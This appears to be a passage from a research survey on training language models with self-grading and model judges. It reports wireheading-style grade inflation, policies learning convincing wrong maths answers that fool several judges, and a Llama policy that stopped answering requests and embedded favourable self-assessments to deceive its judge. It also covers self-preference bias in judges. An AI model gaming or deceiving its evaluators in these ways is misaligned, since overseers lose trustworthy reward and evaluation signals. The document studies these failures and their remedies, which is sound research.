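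Singh and colleagues provide the best evidence that practice at judging can improve a model's answers. They compared their method with ordinary reinforcement learning, using eight samples per problem for each. Ordinary reinforcement learning used eight programs, while their method used four programs and four judgements. The model trained with their method was more accurate on its first attempts, by 2.9 and 2.7 points on two versions of LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and by 8.7 points on another, CodeContests. CodeContests has only 165 problems, so the size of that gain is uncertain. The judgements could also be checked reliably, because test cases had already shown which programs worked.

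## What goes wrong when a model's judgement sets its reward

Rewarding a model for accurate judgement requires something to check the judgement against. When the judgement itself sets the reward, the policy can increase its reward either by improving its answers or by getting higher grades for answers that are no better.

### Why inflated grades pay

Africa and Ting call the second route wireheading, after experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains' pleasure centres compulsively stimulated themselves instead of seeking food. Most reward hacking exploits a reward that measures the wrong thing, such as length instead of quality. In wireheading, the policy interferes with the measurement. The argument that training leads there goes as follows:

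1. The policy can influence its score.
2. The highest score is always available, however good or bad the work is.
3. Honest work earns less than the highest score on average.
4. The most rewarding policy therefore always takes the highest score, and training pushes the model towards it.

Africa and Ting prove the first half of the conclusion. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a reward one step later counts for only a fraction $\gamma$ as much. Let $a_w$ be the action that secures the top score, and let $r_{\text{task}}$, which is below 1, be the most that any honest action $a$ earns on average. If $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and acting as profitably as possible afterwards, then

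$$Q(s, a_w) - Q(s, a) \ \ge\ 1 - r_{\text{task}}.$$

Taking the top score at every step earns $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, and no policy can earn more. An honest action earns at most $r_{\text{task}}$ now and at most $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ later, so inflating the grade gains at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$. If the best honest work earns 0.7 on average, the gain is at least 0.3.

The lemma predicts inflated grades but not worse answers. A self-grading policy outputs an answer and a grade, and its reward is the grade alone. In the coat problem, "£75, 10 out of 10" and "£80, 10 out of 10" earn the same reward. The reward no longer depends on whether the answer is correct, so any decline in accuracy has to come from side effects of training.

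The lemma also describes the best policy, which training may not find. If the model never gave itself full marks, training would have no such grades to reinforce. This is a small obstacle when the policy writes the grade, because it only has to change a token or two. Premise 3 also fails on questions the policy always answers correctly, because an honest grade is already 1 and inflating it gains nothing.

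### Africa and Ting's experiment

Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on single-digit arithmetic, on deciding whether film reviews were positive or negative, and on summarising news articles in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples, so the model saw each example five times. They compared three conditions:

- *Control.* An external check scores the answer and sets the reward. The model doesn't grade itself.
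- *Honest.* The model answers and then grades its answer, but the external check still sets the reward.
- *Self-grade.* The model receives the same prompts as in the honest condition, and its grade is the reward.

On summarisation, Llama's reward in the self-grade condition rose to about 0.95 while its external score stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. Grade inflation, the average self-grade minus the average external score, was about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and about 0.55 when it didn't. Letting the grade set the reward therefore accounts for about 0.37 of the 0.92.

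The remaining 0.55 may reflect the external score rather than overconfidence. For summaries, that score is ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference. A good summary that uses different words can score 0.2, so a model that reasonably gave it 7 out of 10 would appear to inflate its grade by 0.5. Comparing the two conditions removes most of this mismatch because both use the same scale.

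The 0.37 also combines a rise in the self-grades with a fall in the external score. If summaries in the honest condition scored about 0.20, as they did in the control condition, the average self-grade there must have been about 0.75. In that case, control over the reward raised the self-grades by about 0.20 and lowered the external score by about 0.15. These approximate figures suggest that nearly half of the effect came from worse summaries. One possible cause is that the training procedure also gives the answer's tokens credit for the grade, so it reinforces whatever text happened to precede a high grade.

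On the other two tasks, the models in the honest condition barely inflated their grades, and sometimes underrated themselves. When the grade was the reward, inflation on film reviews was about 0.20. Africa and Ting suggest that ambiguous tasks make inflation more attractive, because the model expects less from honest work. Another, simpler reason for the difference is that a grade can't exceed 1, so inflation can't exceed 1 minus accuracy. A model that classifies 80% of reviews correctly can't inflate its grades by more than 0.20.

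Mistral reached an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating the grades it gave itself. Africa and Ting conclude that a capable enough model may both solve the task and inflate its grade, treating them as separate sources of reward. But single-digit arithmetic is easy for a model of this size, and the self-grade reward gives no direct credit for a right answer. Most of the accuracy may therefore come from ability the model had before this training.

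Africa and Ting caution that larger models might resist grade inflation or exploit it more subtly. In a forum post, *[Paper] Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, they say the problem isn't a huge concern at present because developers usually curate self-evaluation data before training on it. They expect more trouble from models that learn continuously without supervision. A reader pointed out that Llama's arithmetic accuracy seemed to rise near the end of the run, and the reply was that the rise fell within wide error bands. Longer training might not settle the question, because once every grade is close to the maximum, rewards barely differ from their average and learning nearly stops.

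### When the policy can persuade the judge but not set the score

Most of the methods in earlier sections base the reward on the verdict of a judge, often a frozen snapshot of the policy, which is shown the answer in a separate call. The policy doesn't write its reward into its own response. This weakens each premise of the argument.

| Premise | The policy writes its own grade | A frozen snapshot grades the answer separately |
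|---|---|---|
| The policy can influence the score | Completely | Only through the text of its answer |
| The highest score is always available | Yes | Only if some text persuades the judge and the policy can find it |
| Honest work earns less | Whenever an honest grade would be below the maximum | Whenever the judge rejects some honest answers, or gives them less than full marks |

We can work out when persuasion pays. Suppose the policy gets a fraction $p$ of its answers right, and the judge accepts a fraction $t$ of right answers, $f$ of ordinary wrong answers and $f^*$ of wrong answers that are unusually convincing. Writing convincing wrong answers earns more than ordinary work if

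$$f^* > p\,t + (1-p)\,f.$$

If $t = 0.96$, $f = 0.65$ and $f^* = 0.91$, which are close to measurements described below, a policy that is right 20% of the time averages a reward of 0.71 from ordinary work. It would get more from convincing wrong answers, which average 0.91. A policy that is right 90% of the time already averages 0.93, so switching to convincing wrong answers would lower its reward. Right answers get the highest reward in both cases, 0.96, so a policy that could easily learn to be right would still gain by doing so. The danger is greatest when the policy is often wrong and can learn to be convincing more easily than it can learn to be correct.

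### Zhou's hidden-anchor audit

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested this with Qwen3-4B on GSM8K's school maths problems. The model wrote four answers to each training question and judged each one without access to the reference answer. Zhou then trained it with DPO to prefer answers it had accepted over answers it had rejected. After two rounds, Zhou compared the judge's verdicts on 1,319 test questions with the "hidden anchor", an exact-match check that neither the policy nor the judge had access to.

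During self-play, in which one model both writes and judges answers, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while true accuracy stayed at about 0.20. The gap between the two was already 0.51 before training, and self-play widened it by about 0.23, to 0.74. The judge was lenient from the start, accepting 65% of wrong answers. Because so few answers were right, about 72% of those it accepted were wrong.

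When Zhou kept the original judge fixed on a sample of 128 questions, the fraction of wrong answers it accepted still rose from 0.65 to 0.89, so a more lenient judge can't explain the increase. The number of wrong answers hardly changed, so the policy had learned to make its mistakes more convincing. The wrong answers were shorter than before and neatly structured, with errors in the arithmetic. In a control run that used the same algorithm and data but set the reward by exact-match correctness, the gap between the judge's pass rate and true accuracy moved by less than 0.01.

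The policy's low accuracy was deliberate. Zhou made it answer in a terse format that suppressed its reasoning, in order to leave room for errors. If $a$ is the policy's accuracy, the gap is

$$(1-a)\,f - a\,(1-t) \ \le\ 1-a.$$

The same ceiling limits grade inflation. When the policy could reason before answering, its accuracy started at 0.76 to 0.88, and the gap after training was only 0.09 to 0.13. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions where the model was 89% accurate, the judge slightly underrated the answers. The main result therefore applies to a policy working near the limit of its ability, which is also where developers would most like to use self-rewarding.

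The failure didn't occur in every run. Zhou repeated the procedure five times with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge. In three runs the gap widened from 0.41 to between 0.56 and 0.63, and in the other two the judge's pass rate hardly changed.

### Errors that other judges share

If only a policy's own judge accepted its convincing mistakes, developers could catch them with a different judge. Zhou had several judges reassess the Qwen3-4B policy's wrong answers without further training.

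| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before self-play | Wrong answers accepted after one round |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama, all three accepting | 44% | 55% |

Every judge accepted more wrong answers after self-play, including the judges that had taken no part in training. The increase was 20 to 25 points for the two larger Qwen models and only 9 for Llama, so the policy may have learned something specific to Qwen judges. Gemma's increase of 15 points is hard to compare with these because Gemma already accepted so many wrong answers before self-play that its rate had much less room to rise.

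Requiring judges from three model families to agree didn't solve the problem. After training, they still unanimously accepted 55% of the wrong answers. If their mistakes had been independent, that figure would have been about 47%, so shared blind spots added about eight points. Most of the failure came from each judge being lenient by itself. Shared blind spots mattered more for programs written by a smaller Qwen model, where three judges unanimously accepted 16% of wrong programs, about 2.4 times the rate expected from independent mistakes.

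Using the agreement of all three judges as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the reward, rose from 56% to 85%. Zhou explains this with a model in which all judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. In that model, any rule for combining their votes also depends on plausibility, so a sufficiently plausible wrong answer will pass.

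### Making the judge answer first

Zhou also told the judge to recompute the answer and reject when uncertain, but it still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers. When he made it write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, which remained visible throughout, the rate fell to 1.2%, or about one wrong answer in the sample. The judge's own answer was correct 97% of the time, so it could evidently solve the problems but had not used that ability when assessing the policy's answers.

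A judge that solves each problem independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so it can't accept wrong answers more often than it gets the problems wrong. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems without seeing the policy's answers, so it could accept wrong answers on at most 7% of them. When Zhou used this kind of verdict as the reward, the judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers. The new reward prevented the inflation, but the policy's accuracy stayed about the same.

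This remedy worked partly because the judge was much better at the task than the policy. Both started from the same model, but the policy had to answer tersely and was right only 20% of the time. A developer would normally let the policy reason too, which removes most of the judge's advantage. Suppose both make the same mistake about the coat and answer £80 in ten of sixteen attempts. A judge that commits to its own answer first will accept £80 about 63% of the time and the correct £75 only about 38% of the time. The reward then measures the model's agreement with itself, which can lead to the collapse seen with voting rewards.

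Having a judge solve the problem itself before grading can make a weak judge overrate answers more. In a test on code, Zhou had a judge select the best of 16 programs and measured how far the judge's pass rate for the selected programs exceeded the rate at which they passed their tests. Solving the problem first reduced this gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but increased it from 0.59 to 0.64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The method also needs answers that a program can compare, so it doesn't extend directly to essays or advice.

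### Judges that reason

Another possible remedy is to let the judge reason before giving its score. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared judges with and without reasoning on general requests that have no answer key. They used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the standard of quality. It scored about 164,000 answers on a scale of 0 to 9, and they trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce the scores. These judges then supplied the rewards for up to 1,200 steps of GRPO, and gpt-oss-120b assessed the resulting policies.

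In the table, agreement is measured on a scale where 100 is perfect.

| Judge during training | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | How gpt-oss-120b scored the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Scores rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with written criteria for each request | 89.7 | Same pattern |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | Same pattern |
| 4B, reasoning learned by imitating gpt-oss-120b | 85.9 | Scores kept rising |
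| 8B, reasoning learned by imitating gpt-oss-120b | 89.3 | Scores kept rising |

In almost every run, the judge used in training eventually gave the policy close to full marks. A judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed set of answers poorly predicted how gpt-oss-120b would rate the policies trained with that judge. The 4B reasoning judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly less than the 14B judge without reasoning, yet it trained policies that gpt-oss-120b rated far higher. A larger judge without reasoning delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. A penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't prevent it either.

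The Llama-3.1-8B policy's scores rose even though it had stopped answering requests, which Liu and colleagues discovered when they read its outputs. Its responses misled the judge, gpt-oss-120b, partly by including a favourable assessment of themselves. All of the more than 100 outputs the researchers inspected used this strategy, and it worked even when the judge's prompt included explicit warnings. It also misled GPT-4.1, which the policy had never trained against. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 gave this small model 89.6%, more than the 85.2% listed for Gemini 2.5.

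The reasoning judges imitated gpt-oss-120b better, and the policies learned to exploit what the judges and gpt-oss-120b had in common. The policies took time to discover this strategy, improving slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. A shorter experiment could have led to the conclusion that reasoning judges were safe.

### Does it matter that the judge is the same model?

The most deceptive policy in that experiment was a Llama model judged by a Qwen model, so a policy can exploit a judge that is a different model. A model that judges itself might add a further problem called self-preference, which means favouring an answer because the model wrote it or because it resembles what the model would write.

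Panickssery and colleagues reported early evidence in 2024 that language models could recognise their own news summaries, and that this ability correlated with preferring them. But a model that often chooses its own answers may be writing better ones. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore compared each judge with the majority verdict of three other models. When Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B competed, Qwen as judge gave itself a win rate of 52.3%, and Llama as judge gave Qwen 50.0%. The three outside models gave Qwen 54.5%, so the gap between the two judges is not evidence that Qwen favoured itself.

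By this measure, self-preference was smaller in larger models, falling from 41.7 points for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to 2.1 points for one with 14 billion. Writing style accounted for part of the self-preference. When Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both sides' answers in a common style, the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B's self-preference fell from 18.7 points to 7.2.

A study of newer models found self-preference in all of them. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers with the authorship hidden. On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the average rank the other seven gave them. The difference ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

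The size and even the direction of the bias depend on how it is measured. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, but ranked them 2.22 places higher. It probably scored all answers strictly, but its own less strictly than the rest. Rankings matter more than raw scores for training with GRPO, because a judge's general strictness cancels out.

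Comparing judges on the same answer removes the effect of its quality, but doesn't show which judge is right. A model could detect real merits in its own answer that the other seven judges miss. Doctors could settle this, but they haven't finished reviewing the answers.

Judges seem to respond more to a text and its style than to who wrote it. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the authors' names, the bias fell by only 0.09 places. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, asked Claude Opus 4.6 to check judgements for bias, telling it either that the judgements were its own or that another model had made them. Its accuracy after the check differed by at most 0.8 percentage points between the two cases.

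### How much of the preference is really for the self

A judge may also vote for its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it. A model that couldn't solve a problem may be unable to recognise a wrong solution from any source. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by repeating four earlier studies with an extra control.

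One study took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a competitor's and measured how likely the judge was to choose its own. It then replaced the judge's answer with another model's, which was also worse than the competitor's, and measured again. Only the difference between the two rates counts as self-preference. A judge that chooses its own worse answer 54% of the time and another model's worse answer 34% of the time has a self-preference of 20 percentage points.

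| Judge and task | Chose its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 35.5% | +0.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MMLU | 53.9% | +2.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MMLU | 60.0% | +12.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 62.0% | +19.3 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 65.4% | +23.3 points |

Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after this control. In the first row, which repeats part of the 2024 study of news summaries, GPT-4 was less likely to choose its own inferior summary than an inferior one from another model.

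The remaining self-preference was concentrated in certain models and tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it grew steadily with the size of the Qwen model. This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' findings, despite the apparent conflict, because Roytburg and colleagues looked only at cases where the judge's own answer was worse. Larger models have fewer such cases, so they can be more biased in each one and still give themselves less undeserved credit overall. The samples are also small, with only 50 cases for the largest Qwen model.

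In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models and also found that the more capable ones often showed as much self-preference as the less capable ones, or more. They compared only answers that two strong outside models had scored within 0.25 points of each other out of ten. Having the judge compare answers on one quality at a time, such as accuracy or clarity, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

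Other measurements vary with the judge and the task:

- *Play Favorites* (2025) found self-preference in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost none in two weaker Claude models, and the opposite in Llama 3 8B.
- *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found modest leniency towards answers from the judge's own family after allowing for how strict each judge was and how often each model failed.
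- *GAUGE* (2026), which tests agents in simulated conversations with users, found a same-family advantage of 0.75 points on a seven-point scale. The judges from the two companies still ranked the agents in nearly the same order.
- *BAITBENCH* (2026), which tests whether agents take illegitimate shortcuts, found no significant leniency in either its Claude judge or its GPT judge.

### From a biased judge to a biased policy

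All these studies measure judges, and none trains a policy on the judges' verdicts. A bias that distorts a leaderboard may have no effect on training. In GRPO with a self-judge, for example, the policy writes every answer in the group, so an equal bonus for all of them cancels out. Self-preference can affect training directly when the policy's answers are compared with text from people or other models, or when an answer has to reach a fixed score to enter the training data.

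A judge's bias towards familiar text could still matter when all the answers in a group come from the policy, because some may be more typical of the model than others. If the judge gives those answers higher scores, training would make the policy more uniform, much as confidence rewards do. Ansari and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges rated predictable text more highly than people did, which is consistent with such a bias.

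None of the experiments described so far swaps a self-judge for an unrelated judge of equal accuracy and changes nothing else. Zhou came closest by training the same kind of Qwen policy against a Llama judge. After training, the gap between pass rate and accuracy was 0.40, compared with 0.74 for the self-judge.

Much of that difference was there before training. From the two judges' error rates, we can calculate starting gaps of about 0.33 with Llama and 0.51 with Qwen. If Llama also supplied the final pass rate, training widened the gap by about 0.07 with the outside judge and 0.23 with the self-judge. Before training, Qwen accepted about 96% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones, while Llama accepted about 75% and 48%. The differences between these rates, 0.31 for Qwen and 0.27 for Llama, show that the judges were about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones, although Qwen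 accepted more wrong answers and Llama rejected more right ones. The final Llama figure comes from only 128 questions and varied by about 0.09 between runs, so the comparison suggests a disadvantage of self-judging but doesn't establish one.

An outside judge can also pass on its weaknesses. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that a doubt shared by the judges becomes a refusal in the trained model, and that using a jury of judges preserves it. Using several outside judges instead of the policy therefore removes self-evaluation but may leave the error in the reward.

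The best evidence that the judge's identity can matter comes from *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies whether a judge's hidden traits can reach a policy through the judge's scores alone. In one setup, the trait was a preference between warblers and slugs. The differences between the judges' scores pushed the policy towards the trait in all 16 runs when the judges came from the policy's own model, but away from it in 13 of the 16 when judges from another family scored the same text.

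These results show which way the scores pushed at the start of training, and the underlying correlations are only about 0.1 in either direction. By the end of training, the other family's scores also pushed weakly towards the trait in 12 of 16 runs. A judge from the same family as the policy wasn't enough to reproduce the effect of the policy's own model. The trait affected an 8-billion-parameter judge's scores in a pattern that matched that judge's own model. That pattern correlated only weakly with the one from the policy's own judge, whether or not the two came from the same family.
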